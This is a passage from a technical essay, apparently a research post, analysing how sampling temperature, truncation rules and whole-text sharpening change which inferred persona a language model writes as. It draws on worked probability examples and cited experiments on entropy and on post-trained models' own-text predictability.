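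High temperatures create the opposite problem in peaked distributions, where nucleus sampling can keep too many words. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows whose next word is "light" with a probability of 98.3 percent. At T = 3 this probability falls to 34.4 percent. Nucleus sampling then also keeps "water", "moisture" and "a", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

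Newer rules are meant to avoid this sensitivity. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) keeps only "Paris" after "The capital of France is" at both T = 1 and T = 5. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) sets the cutoff at the sum of the squared probabilities. In the signature-word example that sum is 0.183, just below each shared word's probability of 0.19, so this rule would shut B out until B's weight reached one third. Both rules are designed to produce coherent text, but text can stay coherent at high temperature even when minority speakers are shut out.

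### How much of the tail is error

The main defence of truncation is that the tail of the distribution is unreliable, so removing nonsense tokens helps a persona stay in character. Hewitt and colleagues treat a model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. Training encourages smoothing because the penalty for a token grows without limit as the probability the model gave it approaches zero, so the model learns to give every token a little probability.

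The unbiased sampling used in the worked examples preserves every persona's share, but it can also produce texts that no coherent persona would write. If nonsense words have a combined probability of 0.5 percent at each position, 63 percent of 200-token texts will contain at least one. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, for GPT-2 Large. An accurate model's own samples should have about the same perplexity as human text. Human text scored 12.4, nucleus samples at 0.95 scored 13.1, and unbiased samples scored 22.7. They attribute the unbiased samples' higher perplexity to unlikely tokens that make it harder for the model to continue the text well.

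Language mixing is a practical example. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examined answers to 15 Chinese prompts by Cohere's Command R model. English appeared at nine of the 1,500 sampled positions, where the nucleus contained 3.6 tokens on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Among answers with no whole lines in the wrong language, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share without stray English words from 86.5 to 96.3 percent across six languages. Narrowing the nucleus from 0.75 to 0.1 added only about one more point.

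This defence does not justify removing B's signature word, even on Hewitt and colleagues' own account. They suggest that smoothing supplies at most about 20 percent of the distribution, spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each nonsense token would get a probability of about 0.000004. A word at 0.05 is more than ten thousand times as probable, so it can't be noise of this kind. Their argument supports a very low cutoff, and they developed epsilon sampling and a variant that adjusts to entropy because nucleus sampling removes too much.

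Errors may be more concentrated than that. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove a guarantee that needs no assumption about smoothing. If the model underestimates every valid token by at most 10 percent, the valid tokens together keep at least 0.9 of the probability. A single invalid token can then have at most 0.1, and a cut at 0.1 is certain to remove it. Such a cut would also remove B's signature word, and Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds inevitably discard valid tokens. No threshold can remove an invalid token while keeping a less probable valid one, and invalid tokens are sometimes more probable in practice. In one of Marchisio and colleagues' examples, the stray English word was the third most probable option, with a 22 percent chance of selection, so removing the tail would have left it in place.

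The tail of the distribution contains both rare but valid tokens and errors. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they could calculate. The models underestimated well-formed sequences, especially rare ones, and overestimated ill-formed ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. A rare persona may therefore have too little probability even before truncation, and be in the same region of the distribution as erroneous text.

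These opposite errors could explain a puzzling result from Garcés Arias and colleagues, who found that people choose tokens from the excluded region about as often as the models' probabilities imply. Nucleus sampling at 0.9, for instance, removed about 8 percent of the probability and 8.8 percent of the human tokens. If the tail were mostly nonsense, people should have used it much less. But a model that gives too much probability to nonsense and too little to good rare words could produce the same total, and they caution that the match doesn't rule out model error.

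Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, describe truncation as a trade of recall for precision, in which the model can produce fewer texts but a larger share of those it produces are good. They think this is often a sensible trade, because readers notice a bad text but may never notice a missing one, especially if it differs from an available text by one interchangeable word. That reasoning is weaker for personas, because a signature word changes which persona writes the rest of the text and so isn't interchangeable with a shared word.

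At ordinary temperatures the gain in precision may also be small. La Rosa tested truncation on six models whose accuracy held up well as temperature rose. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, no truncation rule clearly beat plain temperature sampling on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Truncation helped a lot at 1.3 on models whose output had started to become incoherent. All the models were post-trained and had at most 12 billion parameters, and the tasks had one correct answer, so the results are weak evidence about long fiction from a base model.

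A low probability threshold, as in epsilon sampling, would protect B in the example, but not a persona that is rare enough. If a persona has a weight of 0.00001 and uses a certain word 40 percent of the time, that word has a probability of 0.000004, the same as a nonsense token under Hewitt and colleagues' assumptions. The two would differ only in the text that follows, which the persona's habits would make predictable after its own word but not after nonsense. Top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p all remove tokens before that text is generated. Finlayson and colleagues tried using the structure of the network's output layer to identify valid tokens regardless of their rank. Their pilot study had promising results, but they did not test whether this method preserves rare speakers.

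## When the most predictable persona beats the most probable one

Low temperature favours the dominant persona only if that persona supplies the most probable tokens. A dominant persona that spreads its probability over many alternatives may not supply them, because each alternative can be less probable than another persona's stock phrase.

### Six openings against one

Suppose persona A has a weight of 0.6 and begins its texts in six different ways, all equally often. Persona B has a weight of 0.4. It uses one opening 90 percent of the time and a second one 10 percent. Each opening is a single token, and the personas have none in common. With these illustrative numbers, the next-token probabilities are

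each of A's six openings: 0.6 / 6 = 0.10

B's usual opening: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

B's other opening: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

Greedy decoding takes B's usual opening every time, so A never writes a text, although A is the more probable speaker. At T = 0.5 the squares are 0.01 for each of A's openings and 0.1296 and 0.0016 for B's. B therefore gets 0.1312 / 0.1912, or 69 percent of texts. The first token identifies the speaker with certainty, so these shares are final:

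| Temperature | Texts by A | Texts by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 99% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

B overtakes A at a temperature of about 0.73, well within the range people use. Halving the temperature here moves 29 texts in a hundred away from the leading persona, whereas in the yes/no example it moved five in a hundred towards the leading persona.

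Truncation can raise or lower B's share. Top-k with k = 3 keeps B's usual opening and two of A's, which gives B 64 percent. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes only B's rare opening, so B's share falls slightly, to 37.5 percent. Min-p at 0.1 keeps all eight openings when used alone. If a temperature of 0.5 is applied first, each of A's openings has only 0.077 times the probability of B's usual one, so min-p removes all six, and the user never sees A even though it has a weight of 60 percent.

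When personas share no openings, their shares at temperature T have a simple form. With α = 1/T,

share of z ∝ w(z)^α · Σ p(x | z)^α, with the sum over all openings x

At α = 2, the sum is the chance that two independent texts by the same persona begin the same way, which is 1/6 for A and 0.82 for B. Multiplying by the squared weights gives 0.36 / 6 = 0.060 for A and 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.131 for B. Low temperature thus favours personas that are heavily weighted and predictable. A would need a weight above 0.69 to stay ahead of B at this temperature.

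The register of a chat assistant is a plausible real example of B. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, the exponential of its average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. Post-training typically cut it by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. When the experimenters began a base model's text with a few words in the style of a post-trained model, the branching factor also dropped rapidly, so a very predictable way of writing was available before any post-training. Whether low temperature leads a base model to write this way unprompted depends on that style's weight and on how varied the competing speakers are.

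### A more predictable neighbour

Personas that use the same words can produce a stronger effect, though a slower one. Let A say "yes" 80 percent of the time and B 82 percent, and suppose A is almost certain to be the speaker. At T = 0.5 the sampler draws "yes" with probability 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.941. Each "yes" adds ln(0.82 / 0.80) = 0.0247 nats to B's log-odds, and each "no" subtracts ln(0.20 / 0.18) = 0.1054. The average change per token is

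0.941 × 0.0247 − 0.059 × 0.1054 = +0.017 nats

B gains even though A has nearly all the weight. At temperature 1 the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.0247 − 0.2 × 0.1054 = −0.0013, so A would stay ahead.

This happens because A's text at T = 0.5 is 94 percent "yes", which is closer to B's habits than to A's own. The model doesn't correct for temperature, so it attributes the extra uniformity to the speaker. B gains weight on average whatever the current weights are, so it eventually becomes dominant in every text, however small its starting weight. Starting from 1 percent, B needs an average of about 270 tokens to match A's weight at T = 0.5 and about 500 at T = 0.7. A can keep its lead indefinitely only above a temperature of about 0.96.

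In this case low temperature undoes lock-in. If a third persona said "yes" 84 percent of the time, the text would then drift towards that one. A series of neighbouring personas, each more predictable than the last, would produce the falling entropy that G. and Lindsey observed when they sampled a Llama base model at low temperatures.

The advantage goes to a more predictable persona only if it shares A's habits. A rival that says "no" 95 percent of the time is more predictable than A, but lowering the temperature makes A's text resemble this rival even less. In the earlier yes/no example, the two personas were equally predictable and favoured different words, so neither had this advantage.

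### Tokens or whole texts

The earlier comparison between low temperature and sharpening whole texts involved two equally predictable personas, so it didn't show how predictability affects the two methods. As a formula, whole-text sharpening is

q(text) = p(text)^α / Σ p(text′)^α, with the sum over all possible texts

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du call this the power distribution. Setting α = 1/T makes it comparable with ordinary temperature. To weight a candidate next token, the power distribution raises the probability of each continuation to the power α and then adds the results, whereas ordinary temperature adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to the power α.

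Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, give an example with two tokens, "a" and "b", and answers of length two. The first token is "a" with probability 0.6. After "a", the second token is "a" with probability 0.9; after "b", both tokens are equally likely. The four answers and their shares are:

| Answer | Unbiased | Whole-text, α = 2 | Token by token, T = 0.5 |
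|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Total beginning with b | 0.40 | 0.213 | 0.308 |

At the first step, token-by-token sampling compares only 0.6 with 0.4, so "b" gets a share of 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.308. Whole-text sharpening reduces this share to 0.213 because no single answer beginning with "b" is very probable.

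Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* that token-by-token sampling sometimes cannot match the sharpened whole-text distribution, even with a different temperature at each step. In their example, two first tokens are equally likely. One leads to texts with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the other to two texts with probability 0.25 each. No temperature can make one first token more likely than the other, but sharpening the whole-text distribution at α = 2 gives them probabilities of 0.576 and 0.424.

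Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, described ordinary token-by-token temperature scaling as "myopic". They imagine a model that can answer "tap cabinet", "tap door" or "close door", each with probability 0.3, or something irrelevant with probability 0.1. A user lowers the temperature to get rid of the irrelevant answers. Two of the good answers share the first token "tap", so that token has a probability of 0.6. If the irrelevant answer is a single token, then at T = 0.5 "close door" falls to 0.20 while the other two good answers rise to 0.39 each. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts instead keeps all three equal. Similarly, if several minor characters open with the same word, their probabilities would add up at that word, and a low temperature would favor them over a character with a unique opening.

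For two personas, the difference between token-by-token sampling and whole-text sharpening depends on when the text identifies its speaker. Suppose A and B again have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but every text begins with the speaker's name, as in the script of a play. At T = 0.5, token-by-token sampling gives A 0.36 / 0.52 = 69 percent of texts, the same share that B got in the six-openings example. This holds however predictable B's writing is after its name, because a persona's predictability affects its share only while the speaker is still in doubt. Under whole-text sharpening, the predictability of the entire text affects the share.

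### Why length favours predictability

Suppose the personas have no texts in common, which is nearly true of long texts. Each text by persona z has probability w(z) · p(text | z). Raising these to the power α and adding them up gives

share of z ∝ w(z)^α · exp((1 − α) · H_α(z))

where H_α(z) = ln(Σ p(text | z)^α) / (1 − α) is the Rényi entropy of order α of the persona's texts. It is a relative of ordinary entropy that gives more influence to probable outcomes as α grows, and it approaches ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. For α above 1, the factor 1 − α is negative, so a persona with high entropy loses share.

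*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the corresponding result for next tokens. The odds of one token against another under whole-text sharpening equal their odds under ordinary temperature multiplied by exp((1 − α)(H − H′)), where H and H′ are the Rényi entropies of what follows the first and second token. In the two-token example, the entropies are 0.198 after "a" and 0.693 after "b", so the factor is e^0.495 = 1.64, which raises the odds of "a" from 2.25 to 3.69 (0.787/0.213).

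The starting weight enters the persona formula once, however long the text is. Entropy accumulates with every token. If B's Rényi entropy is lower than A's by 0.05 nats per token, then at α = 2 and length n

share of A / share of B = (0.6 / 0.4)² · e^(−0.05n)

A's initial advantage of 2.25 to 1 is gone after 17 tokens, and after 200 tokens B leads by nearly 10,000 to 1. If B had started with a weight of 1 percent, it would have needed about 184 tokens to catch up with A. For any starting weights, the more predictable persona ends up with almost the entire distribution if the text is long enough.

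*Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering* (Tawn, Roberts and Rosenthal, 2018) addresses the same problem in statistics, for distributions with several separate peaks. Raising such a distribution to a power β changes the share of each peak as well as its width. For two equally weighted Gaussian peaks in d dimensions, one σ times as wide as the other, the wide peak's share relative to the narrow one becomes roughly σ^(d(1 − β)). The effect is exponential in the number of dimensions, as it is in length for texts. Tawn and colleagues work with β below 1, where the wide peak gains share; by the same formula, the narrow peak gains share when β is above 1. They correct for this by changing the width of each peak separately and keeping its weight fixed, much as a sampler would by drawing the persona first.

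Truncation can also be applied to whole texts. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, removed the same tokens as top-k and nucleus sampling but rescaled the probabilities of complete texts instead of each next-token distribution. A persona's share is then proportional to its weight times the chance that one of its texts contains no excluded token. If truncation excludes 2 percent of one persona's tokens and 8 percent of another's, the chance that a 200-token text contains no excluded token is 0.018 for the first persona and 0.00000006 for the second. Ordinary truncation doesn't reduce the more varied persona's share in this way, because it rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities at every step to make up for those it removed.

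Gareev and colleagues tested both versions on four Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored the samples with MAUVE, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the largest model scored 0.51 under the ordinary method and 0.11 under the whole-text method. The whole-text samples were also shorter and more repetitive. Their shorter length fits the same pattern, since each extra token lowers a text's probability.

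Whole-text sharpening therefore isn't simply the correct form of temperature, because it can favor repetitive texts over sensible ones. Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate texts from GPT-2 and found that quality rose with a text's probability up to a point and then fell. In one of their examples, a sensible continuation of a sports report had a log-probability of −74, while one that mostly repeated the prompt had −14. Unbiased sampling still produces mostly sensible texts because there are so many of them. Sharpening removes that advantage. At α = 2, it makes the repetitive text a further e^60 times more likely relative to the sensible one. To make whole-text sampling usable, Zhang and colleagues had to discard all texts above a probability cutoff, although those texts made up less than 0.5 percent of the original distribution. Even then, it performed worse than the token-by-token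 methods.

### Sampling from the sharpened distribution

A program can't calculate the sum over all possible texts, so it can only approximate the power distribution. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models to imitate it, while Karan and Du used a search at generation time. Their sampler repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites the text from there, and keeps or rejects the new version according to its probability. On mathematics problems, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct answers.

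Such samplers may not follow the persona formula in practice. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that at realistic budgets they mostly keep the most probable candidates and respond little to α. In one run of a related method with 64 parallel candidates and α = 4, the final candidates came from only six distinct beginnings. A simple procedure that periodically kept the most probable partial texts largely reproduced the accuracy gains. A persona's share under such a sampler would depend on whether it happened to supply the most probable candidate. This would still favour predictable personas, but not in the proportions the formula gives.

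Training can make the preference permanent. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained a model to produce sharpened answers in a single pass, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at temperature 1 from 50 to 73 percent on a set of competition problems. Tomihari and Sato show that the power distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for the log-probability of its own texts and penalises departures from the original model. If either kind of training succeeded on open-ended writing, the model itself would give predictable personas more weight. Returning the temperature to 1 would then not restore the original shares, because unbiased sampling would reproduce the new ones.

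### When lower temperature means more entropy

Mattei and Loureiro derive how fast the entropy of a single next-token distribution falls as the temperature drops. The entropy's rate of change with respect to β = 1/T is −β times the variance of the tokens' log-probabilities. Variance is never negative, so lowering the temperature can't raise the entropy.

The numbers behind their two-token language show how the entropy of whole texts can rise all the same. Each token is 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 0, the second token is 1 with probability 0.01, so it is almost always 0. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability 0.51, which is close to a coin flip. The slightly more probable first token thus leads to the uncertain second one. (A sentence in the paper has this the other way round, but the formula and the appendix agree that it is 1.)

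The entropy of the text is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second. Lowering the temperature reduces each of the three distributions' entropies, but it also makes a first token of 1 more common:

| Temperature | Chance that the first token is 1 | Text entropy, token by token | Text entropy, whole-text sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 1.074 | 1.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 1.053 | 0.898 |
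| 0.2 | 0.550 | 1.067 | 0.317 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 1.077 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 0.690 | 1.046 | below 0.001 |

As the temperature drops from 1, the entropy falls at first because the second token after a 0 quickly becomes certain. It then rises as more texts begin with 1, and at T = 0.1 it is slightly higher than it was at T = 1. Below that, the nearly even choices also become more predictable, and the entropy falls and does not rise again. With whole-text sharpening, the entropy never rises. That method moves towards 00, the most probable text, with a probability of 0.485, whereas greedy decoding produces 11, with a probability of only 0.26.

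If the first token identified a persona, token 1 would mark the slightly more probable and much more varied one. A low temperature would favour this persona because of its small lead at the first token, before its variety had any effect. The rise in entropy is small, and it depends on two nearly tied first tokens with very different continuations. Mattei and Loureiro leave open for future work whether anything similar happens in real language models.

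Making the distribution for each input more concentrated does not necessarily make the average across inputs more concentrated. Suppose the speaker is either the forecaster or the poet, and the first token is the speaker's name. One prompt gives the forecaster a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4. At temperature 1, the forecaster writes 65 percent of the texts across the two prompts. Under greedy decoding, the forecaster writes every text for the first prompt and the poet writes every text for the second, so the overall split becomes even although neither prompt produces any variety.

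## Whether models treat their own output as evidence of who is speaking

The worked examples assume an ideal Bayesian model. A real network would behave like one only if premises 1, 2 and 4 hold: its predictions mix personas by weight, its own tokens change those weights, and it does not correct for the sampler's effect on those tokens. Experiments partly support premises 1 and 2. There is less evidence for premise 4, and post-training complicates it.

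### Persona weights in supplied text

Most of the evidence on persona weights comes from text that experimenters put into the context. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" Each came with the answer that a particular persona, such as a psychopath, would give. The answers stood in the assistant's turns, as if the model had written them. The probability that the model then gave to the persona's answer to a new question closely followed

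log-odds of the persona = starting log-odds + c · N^(1−α)

where N is the number of answered questions, and c and α are fitted constants. On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98.

Bayes' rule predicts that evidence adds up in log-odds. An exact Bayesian model would have an α of 0, because each example adds the same amount of evidence on average, but Bigelow and colleagues found that the evidence grew more slowly than that. If α were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples.

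Discounting evidence in this way would weaken the temperature effect. Suppose the model in the yes/no example counted each word at half its proper value as evidence. Persona A's weight would become 0.696 after a "yes" and 0.495 after a "no", instead of 0.778 and 0.391. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would then add 0.008 to A's expected weight, compared with 0.015 under exact updating. A's expected weight would also rise from 0.600 to 0.604 at temperature 1, instead of staying constant.

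Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked inside the network for the weights it gives to each possible source. They started with small networks trained on known mixtures of sources, such as dice with different biases. For each source, they found a characteristic direction in the hidden state, the list of numbers a network computes at each token. The hidden state was approximately a weighted average of these directions, and the weights tracked the exact Bayesian weights. When they replaced the network's weights for the sources with their own values, its predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture.

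They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of first-person statements by one of three personas (psychopathic, interested in science or agreeable), followed by the line "Another statement about myself:". For the psychopathic lists, the coefficient on the matching persona rose steadily:

| Statements supplied | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the psychopathic persona | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

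The first value is one third by construction. This is probably the closest thing to a measured persona weight in a large language model. Yan and colleagues call the evidence qualitative because nobody knows what the correct weights would be. They also haven't yet tested whether changing the coefficients in a large model changes what it writes.

One of their results fits the Bayesian reading poorly. They mixed psychopathic and science-loving statements in lists of 32, and the psychopathic coefficient rose almost in proportion to the share of psychopathic statements, with a correlation of 0.985. A model inferring a single speaker should strongly favour the majority persona. Even if each statement multiplied the odds of its own persona by only 1.5, 24 statements from one persona and 8 from the other would give odds of 1.5¹⁶, or about 660 to 1. The coefficient may instead reflect the average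 content of the list, or the model may treat the list as describing a psychopath who likes science.

### Tests of Bayesian consistency

In earlier work, Falck and colleagues tested whether models update like Bayesians at all. They showed models 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 further flips, most models kept their average prediction steady, as a Bayesian model would, although GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted. When the test used numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They concluded that this kind of learning from context isn't Bayesian.

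Later work softened the conclusion. Kim and colleagues found that drift in repeated answers died out after about five answers, and that first putting five independently drawn answers into the context largely suppressed it. They suggest that a model's past answers act as a summary of its uncertainty. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that predictions can stay close to those of a Bayesian reference model even when exact consistency fails.

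These tests provide only indirect evidence about personas. They use exchangeable data, such as coin flips, whose order carries no information. Word order matters in prose, so a model could fail the coin-flip test and still sensibly update its estimate of who is speaking. It could also pass the test without representing speakers at all.

### More than one way to divide a model into personas

Another objection to premise 1 is that the mixture isn't unique. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls the general formula "deliberately broad" because its components can depend on the preceding text in any way. Narrowing them down requires extra assumptions, such as exchangeability.

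In the extreme case, the model itself is the only persona, and its weight is always 1. In the yes/no example, this persona would become more likely to say "yes" each time it said "yes". It would produce every text with exactly the same probability as the mixture of A and B, so nobody could distinguish the two descriptions, however much text they had.

This affects the explanation more than the prediction. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of texts that settle into A's pattern from 60 to 65 percent, whichever description one prefers.

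The weights can also be defined without referring to the network's internals. Suppose a reader labels finished texts of a fixed length as "forecaster" or "poet". The forecaster's weight at any point is then the share of texts the reader would label "forecaster" if unbiased sampling completed them from there. With this definition, the mixture formula, Bayes' rule, the steady average at temperature 1 and the formula for the expected change under a biased sampler all hold exactly for any language model, by the rules of conditional probability.

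The same definition works for classes that have nothing to do with speakers, such as texts that mention rain, so it can't show that a network infers a speaker. Researchers still need to measure how far a typical token moves the weights, and whether the tokens that the sampler over-draws move them towards the leader.

### Entropy in a base model's own text

A base model receives its own output in the same form as a user's text, so it can treat its own statements as evidence. In an example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), a model writes that Maxwell is the author of a text and then receives this claim as part of its input.

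In the most direct experiment on generated text, G. and Lindsey had the base model Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of web text, with 20 continuations at each temperature, and measured the model's entropy at every position. Over the course of the text, entropy stayed about flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature. The sampler therefore affects the model's later predictions through the text it adds to the context.

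Lock-in between two equally predictable personas would look somewhat different. In the yes/no example, the model's next-token entropy is 0.690 nats at the start and 0.611 once either persona has taken over. Entropy reaches the same final value at both temperatures, only sooner at the lower one. The persona account can explain a flat curve at temperature 1 and falling curves below it only if the model drifts towards increasingly predictable speakers, or if the prompt has already settled who is speaking at temperature 1.

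The flat curve may also hide opposing trends. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) points out that a perfectly calibrated model's entropy would stay constant over the text, and finds that the entropy of GPT-2's text rises. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) attributes such increases to accumulating errors, since the model trains only on real text and its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar contexts. At temperature 1, these errors could offset a fall in entropy from any other cause. Low temperatures produce fewer odd tokens, so fewer errors could explain part of the difference between the curves.

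### The appended-token experiment

To find out what drives the change, G. and Lindsey added one token at a time to fixed contexts. For each context they recorded the entropy H of the model's next-token distribution. They then appended a token chosen from one of 20 ranks in that distribution, ranging from the most probable to unlikely ones, and recorded the new entropy H′. The surprise S of the appended token is minus the logarithm of its probability. An approximately straight line described the results:

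(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + b

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, (S − H) / H is the relative difference between the token's surprise, S, and the entropy, H, which is the average surprise under unbiased sampling. The slope a measures how strongly the entropy responds to this difference, and b is the relative change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

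They fitted the line in three conditions: the base model on 50 web passages, the post-trained version on the same kind of passages, and the post-trained version on 20 chat prompts. The slope was similar in all three. The intercept b was near zero for web text in both models but strongly negative in chat.

With b at zero, the formula accounts for the pattern in the base model. At temperature 1, S − H averages zero, so the entropy tends neither to rise nor to fall. At lower temperatures, the sampled tokens are less surprising on average, so the entropy tends to fall. For the five words that could follow "The sky this morning looks", the entropy is 1.42 nats. The average surprise is 1.19 nats at T = 0.5 and 0.92 under greedy decoding, so (S − H) / H averages −0.16 and −0.35, respectively. With an illustrative a of 0.1, the entropy would fall by 1.6 and 3.5 percent per token.

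However, the experiment measures entropy only at the next position. A word can change that entropy for grammatical reasons that no longer apply one word later, whereas evidence about a speaker should have a lasting effect. The chat measurements also all come from the start of the assistant's reply. The strongly negative b may partly reflect how quickly a reply becomes predictable once it has begun, especially since the post-trained model largely settles on a topic before its first token.

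G. and Lindsey also tested whether the network uses surprise. They grouped hidden states by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each group. Pushing hidden states towards the high-surprise averages raised the network's output entropy, and pushing them towards the low-surprise averages lowered it. The network also has an internal representation of its own output entropy, but a similar push along that representation, across a range of 0.93 nats, moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text.

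These results are good evidence that predictable tokens lead to predictable continuations, but much weaker evidence that the model infers who is speaking, because surprise depends on how likely a token was and not on who would have written it. Text that stays on one subject becomes easier to predict as its vocabulary narrows, and copied phrases are easier still, which is also how repetition loops begin. Neither effect requires the model to infer a persona. The fitted line doesn't distinguish tokens that reveal a speaker from equally probable tokens that only continue a phrase, and G. and Lindsey say they haven't established how surprise comes to affect entropy.

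A direct test would track the weight of a persona through generated texts at several temperatures, but no published experiment appears to have done this. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) comes fairly close, though it compares finished texts and doesn't track speakers within them. It scored texts on groups of linguistic features and found no systematic effect of temperature on style in either of two languages. Texts by the same model clustered together whether the temperature was 0 or 1. This counts against a large general shift of register, although prompts that already fixed the register would have left little room for one.

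### Post-trained models and their own text

Post-training greatly lowers next-token entropy in chat. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text without chat formatting. At 0.02 nats, the next token is almost certain, so temperature has little effect at most positions.

The two medians come from different kinds of text as well as different authors. To isolate the effect of authorship, G. and Lindsey ran the model over answers that it and four other post-trained models had written to the same 20 questions. It had the lowest entropy on its own answers, whether they appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without chat formatting. The gap was largest in the assistant's turn. When five models each processed the answers of all five, each had its lowest entropy on its own. The Llama base model showed no such gap on texts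 the post-trained Llama had written.

The effect depends on size. Among post-trained models with about 2 billion parameters it was essentially absent, and at about 70 billion it reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats. It also depends on the stage of training, which G. and Lindsey traced through successive versions of OLMo-3 32B:

| Training stage | Effect of the model's own text on entropy |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference from other models' text |
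| After training on example answers | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
| After training on preferences between answers | Lower in all formats |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower in all formats, with a larger gap |

The effect thus appears before any training on the model's own attempts at a task. G. and Lindsey tentatively suggest that post-training makes the model more confident in assistant text, that its replies then contain more low-surprise tokens, and that these tokens lower the entropy further.

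Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification for post-trained models. Such a model's own tokens affect it differently from other tokens, because text in its own style makes it more confident than comparable text by another model does.

In another experiment, they varied only the persona. They used system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, to have Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write as one of eight characters, then measured its entropy on that text while it was prompted as each of the eight. Entropy was lower when the two characters matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. The base model showed a much weaker effect. When all five models were told to be pirates, or all told to be scientists, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. Predictability therefore depends on both which character is speaking and which model wrote the text.

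### An assistant reading a pirate

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tests how quickly a model adapts to an unexpected speaker. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then ran the model over each answer twice, once under the original role prompt and once under "You are a helpful assistant", and recorded each token's surprisal.

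Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt as under the matching role. The gap narrowed as the answer went on and was considerably smaller by token 80. This pattern would result if the model initially assigned more probability to the Assistant and gradually shifted probability to the pirate.

G. plotted the average over all tokens so far, which may make the adaptation look more gradual than it is. If the assistant prompt added 3 nats to each of the first ten tokens and nothing afterwards, the average gap would still be 0.75 nats at token 40 and 0.375 at token 80. The curves could also converge because the pirate's vocabulary and subject become familiar, even if the model infers nothing about who is speaking. The experiment covers three roles, one question and one model.

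If the mixture formula did hold, the gap would put a limit on the pirate's starting weight. A mixture gives any text at least the probability w(z) · p(text | z), where z is the pirate, so

w(z) ≤ e^(−total extra surprise)

Suppose the average surprise under the pirate prompt was 1 nat per token over the first 20 tokens. The assistant prompt would then have added 20 to 40 nats in total, and the pirate's starting weight would have been at most e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. With so little weight on the pirate, the assistant persona would be fixed before the model wrote its first token, and lowering the temperature could hardly entrench it further.

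G. describes the Bayesian interpretation as speculative and reports evidence against its simplest form. In the main experiment, the model took on various personas and judged whether it had written one-sentence news summaries by 22 characters. As the plain Assistant, it less often said it had written summaries by characters whose text it found unusually hard to predict, with a correlation of −0.81. A simple Bayesian judge would compare its own persona with the one that wrote the text. For distinctive personas such as the pirate and the dragon, this comparison didn't predict the model's answers. Comparing the current persona with the Assistant predicted them better, even when the Assistant had no part in writing the text.

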